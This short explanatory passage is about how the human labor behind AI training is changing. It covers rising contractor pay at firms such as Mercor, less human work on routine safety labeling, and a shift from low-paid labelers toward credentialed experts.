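Paid human work appears to have grown across the industry. OpenAI's projects can now include more than 250 times as many contractors as InstructGPT had. Judging by its revenue, Mercor paid its contractors roughly $2.3 million a day in the first half of 2026. By August it was reportedly paying them more than $4 million a day, a rapid increase if the two figures are comparable.

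Some of that growth may be work that moved from competitors, since Scale AI lost major clients in 2025. Total pay can also rise without anyone working longer if experts earn more per hour. $4 million a day shared among 30,000 people is about $133 each, less than an hour's pay at $150, so either the top rates are unusual or most contractors work very little.

Routine safety labeling, by contrast, can now take much less human work. Anthropic went from about 44,000 human harmlessness comparisons to none in its 2022 experiment. With OpenAI's rules, 518 ratings replaced about 27,000. These reductions are for the same kind of task, and they may spare people from reading a lot of disturbing text. No vendor or developer seems to publish hours worked on safety separately, so outsiders can't tell whether new safety work, such as writing rubrics and attacking agents, has offset these reductions.

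Any new jobs probably go to different people than the old ones did. A worker who labeled descriptions of abuse in Nairobi for less than $2 an hour is unlikely to have the law degree or banking experience that vendors now ask for.
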